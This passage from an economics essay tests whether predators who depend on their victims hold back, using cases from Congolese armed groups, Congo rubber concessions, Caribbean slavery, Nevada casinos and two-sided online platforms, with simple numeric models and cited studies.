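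Sánchez de la Sierra's earlier study includes a model of the same choice, with a surprising result. Suppose a mine produces *y* a year and an armed group taxes it at rate *t*. Let *d* be the group's discount factor multiplied by its chance of still being in control next year. Steady taxation is worth *ty*/(1 − *d*) to the group. If it seizes everything, it gets *y* once, the miners leave, and it then earns a smaller amount *v* each year as a roving bandit. This is worth *y* + *dv*/(1 − *d*). Taxing beats seizing only if

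*t* > 1 − *d* + *dv*/*y*

The miners have a limit too. If they could earn *m* elsewhere, they stay only if *t* is below 1 − *m*/*y*.

For example, let *y* be 100, *v* 10 and *m* 30. The miners will put up with any tax below 70%. A group with *d* = 0.9 keeps its word at any rate above 19%, so any tax between 19% and 70% works for both sides. With *d* = 0.5, the group needs more than 55%. With *d* = 0.3, it needs more than 73%, which the miners will not pay, so no tax can prevent pillage. A lower tax is therefore not always safer for the miners, because a group with an uncertain future may pillage them unless they hand over more each year.

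Henn and colleagues found little sign that the FDLR attacked to punish villagers for siding with the army, or that its fighters had become so poor that they robbed everyone. Richer households were more at risk, and the FDLR kept spies in the villages to find them. Households with ties to officials, militias or chiefs were not clearly more at risk than others. Attacks increased in villages where the group no longer collected regularly, but not in the others. Of the 51 attacks that former fighters described in interviews, 42 were for loot.

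After the campaign, the average household's losses to taxes and theft fell from about $68 a year to about $44. State officers now collected much of the remaining $44 as unofficial taxes. But the yearly chance that a village suffered a kidnapping rose from 6% to about 29%, and the chance that it suffered sexual violence rose from 4% to about 16%.

Villagers paid more under settled rule but were much safer. This seems to be mostly because the FDLR itself did not attack them. Attacks by other armed groups did not rise after the FDLR left, though the army's arrival may have kept some of those groups away.

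An earlier peace agreement, at Sun City in South Africa, avoided the surge in pillage. It gave rebels posts in the national army in return for territory, and the share of affected villages that suffered violence fell from 30% to under 10%. Many new groups formed afterwards, and some demanded army posts, so the agreement probably encouraged others to take up arms in the longer run.

### The rubber concessions

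A century earlier, long control of territory had failed to protect people in the same country. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo Free State as a private possession from 1885 to 1908. In 1892 his government granted large areas in the north to two companies, ABIR and Anversoise. Each had the sole right to the rubber in its area and could tax and police the people who lived there. The rubber came from wild vines, and the companies needed local people to gather it. They also had no legal competitors, so Olson's theory would seem to predict that they would treat those people fairly carefully.

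The companies ruined these people anyway. Villagers had to deliver quotas of rubber as a tax, and armed sentries enforced the quotas by taking hostages, burning villages, and mutilating and killing people. Those who spent their days searching for rubber had little time to grow food, and many destroyed the vines to meet their quotas. By 1906 the rubber was running out and the state had taken back control. Estimates of deaths across the whole Free State run into the millions, though nobody had counted the population beforehand.

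The damage has lasted. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), by Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero, compares people on either side of the old concession borders, which officials had drawn more or less arbitrarily. People inside the former concessions have less education, less wealth and worse health, but they are more trusting and more willing to share income. Their village chiefs provide fewer public goods and are less likely to have been elected.

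Olson's theory can explain some of this. Company agents earned commissions on the rubber they collected and usually left after a few years, so they were as short-sighted as roving bandits even though their employer was not. The vines were also disappearing, and a company that expects to run out of rubber has less reason to preserve the people who gather it.

The more serious problem is with condition 2, that taking more now reduces what people supply later. In Olson's model, people can work less when taxes are heavy, but a man could not do so while a company held his wife hostage. For several years, harsher treatment brought in more rubber, so the companies' dependence on local labour gave them a reason to use force. They would have had a financial reason for restraint only if they had cared about what came after those years.

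### Order and disorder

Olson thought that both sides can gain when a bandit settles down. Boaz Moselle and Benjamin Polak challenged this in *A Model of a Predatory State* (2001), arguing that an organised predator can leave people worse off than disorder. Order may help people produce more, but it also helps the predator take more. Suppose people produce 40 units in disorder, and scattered bandits find and take a quarter, leaving them with 30. A settled ruler then brings peace, and output rises to 50, but the ruler taxes half of it, leaving people with 25.

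The Congolese evidence gives this argument some support. Households in Basile lost less money to armed men after the settled group had gone, and outside groups that settled near mines did not measurably improve welfare.

Olson's side has two good replies. First, the example counts only goods, but much of the harm of disorder is violence. Given the figures from Basile, few people would accept $24 a year in exchange for so much more kidnapping and rape. Second, peace lets people save and invest, so comparing single years understates the benefits of a settled ruler. If output in the example grew by 3% a year under the ruler and stayed flat in disorder, people would be keeping more than 30 units after seven years.

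The second reply depends on the ruler continuing to leave people half. Olson himself doubted that such arrangements last. He thought fast growth under a dictator seldom survives more than one or two rulers, because a successor may be insecure and no one can enforce the old promises. He also claimed only that subjects are better off than under anarchy, which is a low baseline. Some village chiefs in Basile did ask the FDLR's leaders for guards, and the FDLR sent five or six fighters to each village, but the chiefs did not have the option of being free of both the rebels and the raids.

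## Slave plantations before and after the end of the slave trade

Sugar planters in the British Caribbean depended on enslaved people even more than the FDLR depended on its villages. Enslaved people were about nine tenths of the population, and they planted and cut the cane, milled it and boiled the juice. Yet in most of the sugar colonies, more enslaved people died than were born for as long as slavery lasted. Until 1807, planters made up the difference with captives from Africa.

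In a comment on Higman's *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* (1986), the economist Gerald Friedman notes that the British colonies had imported about 1.7 million Africans but held fewer than 800,000 enslaved people in 1810. In the United States, he adds, the black population in 1807 was more than three times the number of Africans ever imported.

Condition 5 is the most obvious possible explanation. Planters needed enslaved workers as a group, but they could replace any individual while the slave trade continued.

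### The price of a replacement

In *Doctors and Slaves*, Sheridan (1985) thinks the low price of imported captives was probably the main reason deaths exceeded births. Planters generally considered it cheaper to buy a worker than to raise one. They also bought more men than women, which kept births down, and they overworked and underfed the people they enslaved.

A calculation shows why this could be profitable. Suppose that driving a worker harder brings in an extra £6 a year but shortens the average working life from 20 years to 8. To keep the same number of workers, the planter must then replace one in eight each year instead of one in twenty. If a replacement costs *K*, the extra deaths cost the planter *K*(1/8 − 1/20), or 0.075*K*, per worker each year. Hard driving is therefore profitable when *K* is below £80 and unprofitable when it is above, although the planter depends on the workers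 just as much in both cases. At a price of £50, the planter gains £6 and spends an extra £3.75 on replacements, while at £100 the extra spending is £7.50.

Raising a child was a slower investment than buying an enslaved worker. The mother lost working time, the child might die, and the planter waited years for any return. At 6% interest, a pound spent at a child's birth has cost two pounds by the time the child is twelve. Morgan (2006), in *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*, reports that planters compared the two costs and regarded buying as necessary. About half of the enslaved women in the British Caribbean in the mid-eighteenth century had no children.

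Contemporaries disagreed about whether planters discouraged births. James Ramsay, a clergyman on St Kitts, wrote in 1784 that some managers were openly pleased when a woman miscarried, because she would have no child to look after. A millwright who had worked in Jamaica for 15 years told Parliament that overseers on absentee owners' estates said they would rather the children died. James Tobin, a former planter, replied that mothers got at least a month off and shorter hours while they were nursing. Both sides were campaigning, so neither was neutral. Most owners probably didn't want babies to die, since even a baby had a sale price. More likely, they were unwilling to give up much of the mothers' work to keep babies alive.

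A rising price did not guarantee restraint either, because the gains from driving workers hard could rise with it. Eltis, Lewis and Richardson (2005), in *Slave prices, the African slave trade, and productivity in the Caribbean, 1674–1807*, used the prices of nearly 230,000 captives to estimate the average productivity of enslaved workers, and found that it rose throughout the Caribbean. If the extra £6 in the example becomes £9, driving workers hard pays at any price below £120. A planter could then pay twice as much for a captive and still have no reason to treat anyone better.

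### What planters changed

Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, ending the legal supply of new captives. Planters had already begun to adjust by then, so comparing the years before and after the ban is not a clean test. Abolitionists had been attacking the trade since the 1780s, and captives had become more expensive. In 1803 a doctor named David Collins advised planters to take better care of pregnant women, partly because of "the extremely increased price of African negroes". *Home-grown Slaves* (Turner 2011) describes how Jamaican planters changed women's work between 1788 and 1807 in the hope of more births. A Jamaican law of 1792 gave overseers £3 for each birth that added to an estate's numbers, and excused women with six living children from hard labour.

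After the ban, one estate manager in Jamaica made almost exactly the restraint argument when he told his employer that planters must now be "satisfied with less produce" and make the work easier. The novelist Matthew Lewis, who had inherited two Jamaican estates, built a maternity hospital and gave a dollar to the mother and another to the midwife for each baby who survived two weeks. Mothers also received a scarlet belt with a silver medal for each child. In 1818 Lewis was disappointed that the more than 330 people on one estate were still having only 12 or 13 children a year.

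These rewards did not change most of the work. According to Higman, women did the same field tasks as men, including digging cane holes and working nights in the factories, with some concessions for pregnancy and nursing. Children joined the gangs at about five or six. Women came to outnumber men in the fields of the older colonies because men could move into skilled trades while women mostly could not, and because slave ships no longer brought a surplus of men. Planters now needed the same women to grow cane and bear children. An essay in History in Focus concludes that the end of the trade put more pressure on enslaved women and brought them into more conflict with the people exploiting them.

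### Births, deaths and heights

The enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834. Registers that Parliament required from slaveholders show how the colonies differed. The table gives yearly births and deaths per 1,000 enslaved people, using figures that Sheridan reproduces from Higman's work.

| Colony and periods | Births, first period | Deaths, first period | Births, last period | Deaths, last period |
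|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados, 1817–20 and 1829–32 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 40.7 | 30.6 |
| Antigua, 1817–21 and 1824–27 | 18.5 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 25.2 |
| Jamaica, 1817–20 and 1829–32 | 23.6 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 28.0 |
| Trinidad, 1816–19 and 1825–28 | 19.3 | 37.6 | 18.0 | 25.5 |
| Demerara, 1817–20 and 1829–32 | 20.9 | 30.3 | 20.2 | 34.7 |

The registers missed perhaps a fifth to a quarter of births and deaths, because many babies were born and died between counts. Even so, Barbados clearly stands out. It had more women than men, and by 1817 only about 7% of its enslaved people came from Africa, so it had long relied less on imports than the others.

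Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, argues that the table's figures for Jamaica reflect an ageing population rather than worse treatment. Slave ships had brought mostly young adults, and once the ships stopped, the last Africans to arrive grew old and died around the same time. When Ward counts people born in Jamaica separately, they were replacing themselves by the late 1820s. Demerara's enslaved population was ageing too, with the share over 50 rising from 4.3% in 1817 to 14.1% in 1832.

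A comparison with earlier periods has the opposite problem. Sheridan (1983) estimates that in the early eighteenth century Jamaica's enslaved population would have shrunk by about 3.6% a year without imports. By 1829–32 it was shrinking by about 0.5% a year. But Africans died in especially large numbers during their first years in the colonies, so the end of the trade would have removed those deaths from the figures even if planters had changed nothing.

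Height and child survival are better measures of treatment, because both depend heavily on food and care. *The amelioration of British West Indian slavery* (Ward, 2018) uses the recorded heights of runaways and former slaves held in Jamaican workhouses between 1788 and 1838. Adults born in Jamaica became taller over the period, and their height advantage over those born in Africa grew. Many of these people came from towns, but Ward checked the trend against estate records and evidence from other islands. The registers also show that many more infants and young children were surviving by the end of the period.

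Other historians argue that workloads were rising in these years. Sugar prices were falling and emancipation seemed close, so planters had reason to get as much work as they could from enslaved people before slavery ended. This is an argument about patience (condition 3). Ward replies that planters would hardly have spent money on infants, who would not be productive for years, if they had expected to lose them. This seems right about the children but is weaker on adult workloads, since a planter could feed children better and still overwork their parents.

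Any improvement fell well short of what planters wanted. About a third of enslaved women in the British Caribbean were still childless at emancipation, compared with a tenth in the United States. Sheridan describes the historian Richard Dunn's comparison of Mesopotamia, a sugar estate in Jamaica, and Mount Airy, a plantation in Virginia. Each had 300 to 400 enslaved people.

| Plantation and period | Births | Deaths |
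|---|---|---|
| Mesopotamia, 1799–1818 | 124 | 233 |
| Mount Airy, 1809–28 | 247 | 128 |

Mesopotamia's absentee owner, Joseph Foster Barham, wanted the enslaved population to grow and offered mothers cows as a reward. His manager assured him that the women were not overworked but admitted he could not explain the losses. Dunn rejected the balance of the sexes and African customs as explanations for the difference, and blamed harder work, worse food and more sexual exploitation by white staff.

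### The United States

The American ban on importing enslaved people took effect in 1808, but the enslaved population had been growing since the early eighteenth century, so the ban cannot explain the growth. The main difference was probably the crop. Most enslaved Americans grew tobacco or cotton, and sugar was much harder work. In southern Louisiana, where planters grew sugar, deaths exceeded births even though the workers were American-born. Those planters bought people from other states, about two thirds of them men, so they could replace workers without importing anyone.

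Enslaved populations did not always decline where they grew sugar. Barbados was one exception. *‘Not that of mere accident, but of humane treatment’* (Smith, 2018) describes another, the Grand Sable estate on St Vincent, where births exceeded deaths. But exhausting work seems to have been especially deadly when planters could buy replacements.

A growing population is also poor evidence of good treatment. The economist Richard Steckel estimated that 46% of enslaved children in the United States died before the age of 15, compared with 28% of white children in the South. The population grew because birth rates were very high. Owners in Virginia could profit from this growth by selling young people to the cotton and sugar states, which gave owners a reason to keep children alive but also to take them from their parents.

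### When need leads to more force

The restraint argument depends on workers becoming safer as they become harder to replace. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar suggested that a shortage of workers could be the reason for enslaving them. He began with Russia, which from the later fifteenth century fought long wars that it could not pay for out of taxes. The government gave its soldiers land instead and expected them to live off the peasants' labour. But where land is plentiful, free peasants can farm independently, so a landlord must offer them nearly as much as they could earn on their own. This leaves the landlord with almost nothing, unless the law stops peasants from leaving.

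The Black Death seems to show the reverse. It killed a large part of Europe's population in the mid-fourteenth century and left plenty of land for the survivors. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) sets Domar's thesis against the work of historians who argue that the resulting labour shortage helped end serfdom. Lords in western Europe had to compete for tenants, and a serf who disliked one lord's terms could leave for better ones. Labour was also scarce in much of eastern Europe, yet lords there later tightened serfdom.

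Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, put both effects into one model. In a simplified version, a worker completes a task with probability *a*, which rises with effort, and the completed task is worth *V* to the employer. Life elsewhere would be worth *u* to the worker. The employer can spend money on force, such as guards and patrols, which makes refusing the job worse by an amount *f*. The employer pays a reward *w* for success and punishes failure. To get the worker to accept the job and make the effort, the reward must be

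*w* = *u* − *f* + *h*(*a*)

where *h*(*a*) is the part of the reward that rises with effort. For an enslaved person, the reward might be extra food or a day off. The employer's expected profit is

*a*(*V* − *u* + *f* − *h*(*a*)) − cost of force

Each extra unit of force lowers the reward by one unit. The employer pays the reward only when the worker succeeds, so the expected saving is the probability of success, *a*, which is higher when the worker works harder. Force therefore saves an employer more when workers work harder. It also reduces what the employer must pay for effort, so force and effort rise together.

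*V* and *u* affect the employer's choice only through the gap between them. Suppose *V* is 100 and *u* is 40, and labour then becomes scarce, which raises the price of the crop and takes *V* to 130. If workers have few places to go, *u* may rise only to 50, so the gap widens from 60 to 80 and the employer uses more force. If a nearby town welcomes runaways, *u* may rise to 90, so the gap shrinks to 40 and the employer uses less force. The employer needs the worker equally in both cases, but the worker has better alternatives in the second.

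In the model, labour scarcity can also favour workers. If employers must pay for force before they know whether they will find anyone to use it on, scarcity makes this spending less attractive. Force always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker, so the employer gains less than the worker loses.

Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* tests Domar's model on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Overall, villages with more land per worker had more coercion, as Domar predicted, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. The villages all belonged to one serf society, where lords already had the power to restrict movement. The results show that labor scarcity can increase coercion under those conditions, but it may still have helped to free serfs in western Europe.

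The Caribbean after 1807 looks more like Bohemia, because labour had become scarce but enslaved people had little chance of leaving. Planters in the newer sugar colonies, such as Trinidad and Demerara, moved workers out of coffee and cotton and into sugar, and the share of enslaved people working in sugar rose from 55% in 1810 to 71% in 1830. For a time, slaveholders also sent people from the Bahamas, where births exceeded deaths, to new sugar regions where deaths exceeded births. This trade fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, which implies that a market in slaves makes enslaved people worse off. The people sent to the new regions had become more valuable, and their new owners used them for more dangerous work.

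### Longer lives under slavery

People born into slavery in Jamaica survived better once planters could no longer replace them from abroad. The heights suggest that their welfare also improved compared with the slavery of the 1780s. Compared with life in freedom, they were still badly off, and planters kept the power to whip them and decide what work they did. Planters' new interest in births extended that control further into women's lives.

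Enslaved people still resisted slavery when they had better food and care. In December 1831 they rose up across north-western Jamaica in what became known as the Baptist War, and colonial forces reportedly killed around 500 of them. According to Ward, there had been no sign of harsher treatment on the rebels' estates beforehand. News from Britain had led many to believe that they could claim their freedom.

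When slavery effectively ended in 1838, women and young children left the field gangs wherever they could. In Jamaica many families could find land of their own, which gave them some power to refuse estate work. In Barbados the estates covered nearly all the farmland, so most people had little choice but to keep working for them. Planters elsewhere looked for replacements, and those in Trinidad and British Guiana imported workers under long contracts until the First World War.

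## Casinos and the price of staying in the game

Casino customers come by choice and can leave when they like, unlike the people on a sugar estate. Casinos also depend on repeat business, so they seem to have a good reason not to take too much at once. Anthony Lucas, a professor at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas and a former casino analyst, described this reasoning in KNPR's *Can Players Tell Whether Slot Machines Are 'Loose'?* (2019). A manager who raises the price of playing the slot machines may earn more in the short run, but fears that players will notice and eventually stop coming. This is the restraint argument again, in an industry where regulators publish monthly figures on how much casinos keep.

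### Edge and hold

The house edge is the share of each bet that a casino expects to keep. The hold is the share of a player's starting money that the casino ends up keeping. Both are extraction rates, but the hold is usually much higher, because players bet their winnings again and the edge applies to each new bet.

Roulette shows the difference. The edge is between 2.7% and 5.3%, according to a *House Advantage brochure* for Canadian gamblers. Yet the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Monthly Revenue Report* (2026) shows that roulette tables kept 19% of the money players exchanged for chips in the year to July 2026. With an edge of 5.3%, players must have bet each dollar between three and four times on average. (What Nevada calls "slot hold" is the casino's winnings divided by the total amount bet, so it really measures the edge.)

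Now suppose someone makes $1 bets on a slot machine, 600 times an hour, with an edge of 10%. The average loss is 600 × $0.10 = $60 an hour, so $100 lasts about 100 minutes. In general, the average number of bets before the money runs out is

number of bets = money brought / (size of bet × edge)

Halving the edge to 5% therefore doubles the average time to 200 minutes. It also helps players who leave early, since someone who stops after 20 minutes loses about $10 instead of $20.

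A player who keeps betting the winnings and never leaves will eventually lose the whole $100 at either edge, so the hold is 100% in both cases. This would happen even with no edge, provided the casino never ran out of money, because a long enough losing streak always comes, though the average wait would be infinite. A lower edge delays this player's loss but doesn't prevent it, and it saves the most money for people who would have stopped anyway.

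### Time on device

Some people do play until their money is gone. In *Addiction by Design*, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll draws on fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas to explain why. Heavy machine gamblers described a trance they called the "machine zone", in which their worries and sense of time faded. They played to keep going rather than to win. The industry also wanted them to keep going, and Schüll describes how it designed games, buildings and payment systems to maximize "time on device".

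Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a reader's detailed account of the book, describes extreme cases. Some gamblers disliked winning because it interrupted their rhythm, and some jammed the buttons down so the machine would play by itself. Gambling researchers call playing until nothing is left "playing to extinction". A woman named Sharon spent four days at a casino trying to do this, went home to sleep, found three nickels in her bedroom, and drove back to lose them.

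Casinos can earn more from such players without raising the edge. Buttons and video screens made slot machines three or four times faster than levers and mechanical reels, and the manufacturer Bally aimed for 3.5 seconds per game, or about 1,030 games an hour. At $1 a game and a 10% edge, going from 600 games an hour to 1,030 raises the average loss from $60 an hour to $103.

Designers also made losing feel less like losing. A player who bets 50 cents and gets 20 back has lost 30 cents, but the machine may flash and ring as if the player had won. Software can also make losing symbols come up far more often than a player would expect from looking at the reels. According to Astral Codex Ten, a typical digital machine would pay out 185% of the money bet if every symbol on its reels were equally likely.

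Casinos want people to come back as well as stay. Many give regular customers free credit for the machines, which Vegas Inc's *Are free-play offers a waste of money for casinos?* describes as a way to increase how much they spend and how often they visit. Lucas doubted that anyone knew whether these expensive offers worked. But the offers show that a casino will give up some money today to have a customer next month, as condition 3 requires.

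That kind of patience protects the player's future spending but may not protect their savings. Suppose a player has $20,000 in savings and can spare $300 a month. If the casino's discount factor is 0.99 a month, the monthly spending is worth $300/(1 − 0.99) = $30,000 to it. That is more than the savings, so the casino would do better to leave them alone if taking them meant losing the player for good. But someone who has lost all their savings usually still gets paid next month and may well come back, perhaps hoping to recover the loss, in which case the casino gets both the savings and the monthly spending. Condition 2, that taking more now shrinks later supply, may therefore fail for everything a player owns except the ability to earn.

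In Michigan Public (2026), Schüll traces features of social media apps to the gambling industry. Chatbots that companies design to keep users talking now raise the same worry.

### Whether players notice a higher edge

The manager's fear of driving players away makes sense only if players can tell that the price has risen. Slot machines in Nevada do not display their edge, so players would have to infer it from their own wins and losses.

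This is very hard to do. Suppose one machine has an edge of 5% and its neighbour 10%, and the result of a single $1 spin has a standard deviation of about $10, because most spins lose and a few win a lot. After *n* spins on each machine, the expected gap between the player's losses is 0.05*n* dollars, while luck typically shifts that gap by about 14√*n* dollars. The expected gap reaches twice the typical effect of luck after about 320,000 spins on each machine. At 600 spins an hour, that takes more than 500 hours per machine.

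Lucas and Singh (2011) tested this with computer simulations in *Estimating the Ability of Gamblers to Detect Differences in the Payback Percentages*. They had 10,000 virtual players try pairs of games with different edges, then checked whether each player's results were enough to show that the games differed. Even when the edges were 3% and 12%, the great majority of players' results were not enough to show a difference.

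Real players might notice something a statistical test misses, such as how long their money lasts. In *The house edge and play time*, Lucas and Singh (2021) simulated a year of up to four visits a week, repeating it 100 times under different rules about how much players brought and when they stopped. They counted the spins made by players who ended up losing. Raising the house edge from 7.9% to 12.9%, or from 4.6% to 10%, made little difference to the number of spins in most of the simulations.

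This is compatible with the formula above, in which doubling the edge halves the playing time, because the formula gives an average and a few lucky players can account for most of the difference. For example, if the machine with a 10% edge gains a $5,000 jackpot that comes up once in 100,000 spins, the jackpot returns an average of 5 cents per spin and the edge falls to 5%. A player with $100 gets about 1,000 spins from the original machine, and has about a 1% chance of hitting the new jackpot in that many spins. The winner can play for another 100,000 spins or so, which doubles the average across all players, while the other 99 in every hundred play exactly as long as before.

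Casinos have also let researchers try this on real customers. Lucas ran several field studies, some with Katherine Spilde of San Diego State University, in which pairs of slot machines on casino floors looked identical but had different hidden house edges.

- *A Deeper Look into the Relationship between House Advantage and Reel Slot* (2018) reports results from three casino floors in more than one country. The machines with the higher edge earned significantly more.
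- *Impacts of increased house advantages on reel slots* (2019) followed paired machines for 274 days, to see whether players would learn to tell them apart over time.
- *Pushing the Limits of Increased Casino Advantage on Slots* (2020) used much larger differences in two casinos. The expensive machines again earned significantly more, with no compelling evidence that regular players moved to the cheap ones.

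In some of these comparisons, the cheaper machine was only about three feet away. If players had brought a fixed sum and lost all of it on whichever machine they chose, the two machines would have earned about the same. The expensive machines earned more, so players must have lost more on them in total.

This is a serious problem for the restraint argument. In the one-period model at the start of this report, a taker holds back because people supply less when the rate rises, but people cannot respond to a rate they cannot see. Lucas argues in an article from UNLV that casinos therefore have an opportunity to keep more of each bet. KNPR's *Report Shows Slot Players Can't Detect House Edge* (2019) reports his claim that some already do.

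There are two reasons for caution. The 2021 paper discloses that Lucas has owned shares in three large casino companies and has received money from one of them. More importantly, the field studies compared neighbouring machines. If a casino made every machine more expensive, its customers might run out of money sooner, enjoy themselves less and visit less often, without working out why. A trial of a few machines over several months could easily miss this long-run damage, which is what worried the managers.

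### What Nevada's casinos keep

Nevada's figures offer some evidence that casinos keep a smaller share of bets when they rely on repeat customers. In 2002, slot machines kept 6.18% of the money bet on the Las Vegas Strip, where most customers were tourists, but only 4.53% in North Las Vegas, where most were locals (Schwartz, 2010, *Seeking Value or Entertainment?*). Schwartz's explanation is that a tourist who puts $20 into a machine at most twice a year is less sensitive to the share it keeps than a weekly player, who has clear expectations and plenty of other places to go.

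Part of the gap may arise because locals prefer video poker, which usually has a lower edge. Video poker machines also display what each hand pays, so a determined player can calculate the edge before betting. Casinos may therefore be keeping the edge lower where customers can check it, as the Lucas studies would lead us to expect.

Whatever the reason for the restraint, it has weakened. The table shows the share of all slot bets that casinos kept. The Boulder Strip is an area of Las Vegas that mainly serves locals. The 1993 figures are from Schwartz, those for 2004 to 2024 from the Center for Gaming Research's *Nevada Slot Machines* (2025), and those for 2025 from UNLV University Libraries' *Nevada Gaming Win 2025*.

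| Year | All Nevada | Las Vegas Strip | Boulder Strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | just over 5% | 5.46% | 3.38% |
| 2004 | 5.72% | 6.52% | 4.86% |
| 2014 | 6.40% | 7.41% | 5.64% |
| 2024 | 7.21% | 8.06% | 6.41% |
| 2025 | 7.13% | 7.83% | 6.48% |

The share of bets that casinos kept statewide rose by about a quarter between 2004 and 2024, though it has been roughly flat since 2021. In the year to July 2026, casinos kept 7.10%, or $10.9 billion of about $154 billion in bets. The locals' discount has shrunk because the share kept on the Boulder Strip has nearly doubled since 1993, while the share kept on the Strip has risen by less than half.

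Schwartz attributes the rise up to 2009 mostly to players, who moved to machines with smaller coins and higher edges. In 2009 penny machines kept 10.1% of bets and dollar machines 5.3%. (A spin on a penny machine can cost more than a penny, since someone who bets a penny on each of 50 lines stakes 50 cents.) But players who cannot see the edge are not knowingly choosing to pay more. The move to smaller coins also doesn't explain why the share kept by quarter machines rose from 5.15% in 1995 to 6.43% in 2007. Schwartz credits new technology that sped up play, but faster play increases the number of bets, not the share kept from each. The edges on quarter machines must have risen, or players must have moved to quarter machines with higher edges.

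### Who loses the money

A small group of people loses much of the money, which the average edge doesn't show. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated in 2010 that about 15% of people who played gaming machines every week had a gambling problem, and that they accounted for about 40% of what all players, including occasional ones, spent on the machines.

The Commission combined surveys that screened people for gambling problems with what people said they spent. Gamblers often misremember or understate their losses, and the surveys found few people with serious problems, so the Commission could only estimate that this group's share of spending was between roughly 20% and 60%. The estimate is also old and mostly concerns machines in Australian pubs and clubs. In 2020, a House of Lords committee reported that 60% of the British gambling industry's profits came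 from the 5% of gamblers who had a problem or were at risk of one. This group is broader than the Commission's, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Some concentration is true almost by definition, since the surveys count betting more than you can afford as one sign of a problem. But it still affects a casino's incentives. If 95 of a casino's 100 regular customers lose $500 a year each and the other five lose $10,000 each, those five provide $50,000 of its $97,500 in revenue, or 51%. Limiting each customer's losses to $2,000 a year wouldn't affect the other 95, but it would reduce the casino's revenue by 41%.

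A casino that did this alone might not even help the five, who could lose the rest of their money somewhere else. Competition can lower a price that customers are able to compare, but it also makes it pointless for one casino to turn a heavy loser away (condition 4).

The American Gaming Association, which represents casinos, has given the industry's usual reply, that the problem is "not in the products they abuse, but within the individuals". Most people who play slot machines do not become addicted, which partly supports this view. Astral Codex Ten also describes steps some casinos take, such as using loyalty cards to identify people who may need a counsellor, or letting players set their own spending limits. A game designer in Schüll's book calls such measures "seatbelts that you can refuse to wear".

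The dispute over causes matters for assigning blame, but much less for the restraint argument. Even if every gambling problem began before the person entered a casino, the casino would still earn more from that person than from a customer who stopped after 20 minutes.

### Limits on edges, stakes and losses

A government could limit the edge, the size of each bet or the total loss. These limits work very differently.

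Nevada's legal limit on the edge is so loose that it hardly matters. Slot machines there may keep up to 25% of the money bet, as Velotta reports in *Nevada slot machines are getting tighter, says UNLV report*, but in practice they keep about 7%. In the $1 example, a player would lose $150 an hour at the legal limit and about $43 at the actual rate. Something other than the law must be keeping the edge down, whether competition or managers' belief that players would notice, so the casinos' own interest does more for players here than the legal limit does.

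A stricter limit would save money for people who leave early, but not for anyone who plays until their money is gone. Casinos might also meet the limit by adding rare jackpots, and then most players would not benefit.

Limits on stakes reduce how fast people can lose money. Until 2019, roulette machines in British betting shops accepted bets of up to £100 every 20 seconds. The house edge was 2.7%, so someone betting the maximum each time lost an average of £486 an hour. Betting shops had no commercial reason to lower the maximum bet to £2, but the government then required it, which brought the average loss below £10 an hour.

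However, a stake limit can still allow large losses if play is fast. In 2025 Britain limited bets on online slots to £5 a spin, or £2 for people under 25. Each spin must take at least 2.5 seconds, which allows up to 1,440 spins an hour. If the casino's edge is 5%, someone 25 or older who bets the maximum at that speed can lose an average of £360 an hour, and the stake limit doesn't restrict how long they play.

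A mandatory loss limit is the only one of the three that directly caps what a person can lose. It makes the house edge almost irrelevant to someone who would otherwise play until their money ran out, because play stops at the limit. To work, the limit has to cover every place the person could gamble, which is difficult where many companies compete.

Norway avoided that difficulty by giving its slot machines to a state monopoly. It banned privately run machines in 2007 and later introduced a smaller number of its own, which required a personal card and enforced limits on losses. Surveys taken after the ban but before the new machines arrived found that people gambled less, with little sign that they had switched to other games. These surveys are evidence for removing slot machines rather than for limiting losses on them, but they suggest that people who lose access to one form of gambling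 do not always replace it with another.

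## Online platforms and the share they take

An online marketplace needs two groups, whereas a casino needs only gamblers. Shoppers won't visit a site with nothing for sale, and sellers won't list goods where nobody shops. Uber likewise needs both passengers and drivers, and Apple's App Store needs both iPhone owners and app developers. None of these companies could last long without its sellers, drivers or developers, so according to the restraint argument they should take a modest share. Uber and Amazon took a smaller share in their early years than they do now.

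### Why platforms start cheap

A platform must decide how much to charge in total and how to divide that charge between the two sides of its market. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2002) analyses this choice, starting from the fact that a platform must "get both sides of the market on board". The same total charge can therefore produce very different amounts of trade, depending on how it is divided.

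Suppose a marketplace could host 1,000 trades a day at no cost to itself. Each dollar that it charges buyers per trade puts off a quarter of them, but each dollar that it charges sellers puts off only a sixteenth. With a buyer's fee of *b* dollars and a seller's fee of *s* dollars,

trades = 1,000 × (1 − *b*/4) × (1 − *s*/16)

| Buyer's fee | Seller's fee | Trades per day | Platform gets |
|---|---|---|---|
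| $2 | $2 | 438 | $1,750 |
| $0 | $4 | 750 | $3,000 |
| $0 | $8 | 500 | $4,000 |

Moving the whole $4 fee onto sellers raises the platform's income by $1,250. Doubling that fee to $8 adds another $1,000, although half of the possible trades no longer happen. The platform needs both groups equally, since trade stops if either disappears, but sellers pay the whole fee because buyers are quicker to leave.

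The fees also change over time. A service with network effects becomes more useful as more people join, so a new platform has to attract its first users with low fees or subsidies. Leaving becomes harder once the platform is established, because a seller who moves to another site loses reviews, search ranking and regular customers. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, explain that firms use introductory offers and price wars to win customers they will later have power over, a pattern they describe in one heading as "Bargains followed by ripoffs".

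For example, suppose moving to a rival would cost a seller $30,000 in lost business, and the seller expects to trade for three more years. The platform can charge up to $10,000 a year more than the rival before the seller gains by leaving. If two platforms foresee this, they may compete for new sellers by offering early discounts of up to $30,000. A seller who gets the full amount loses nothing overall. Farrell and Klemperer think competition for new customers can be an adequate substitute for ordinary competition. But it doesn't help sellers who join after the discounts have ended.

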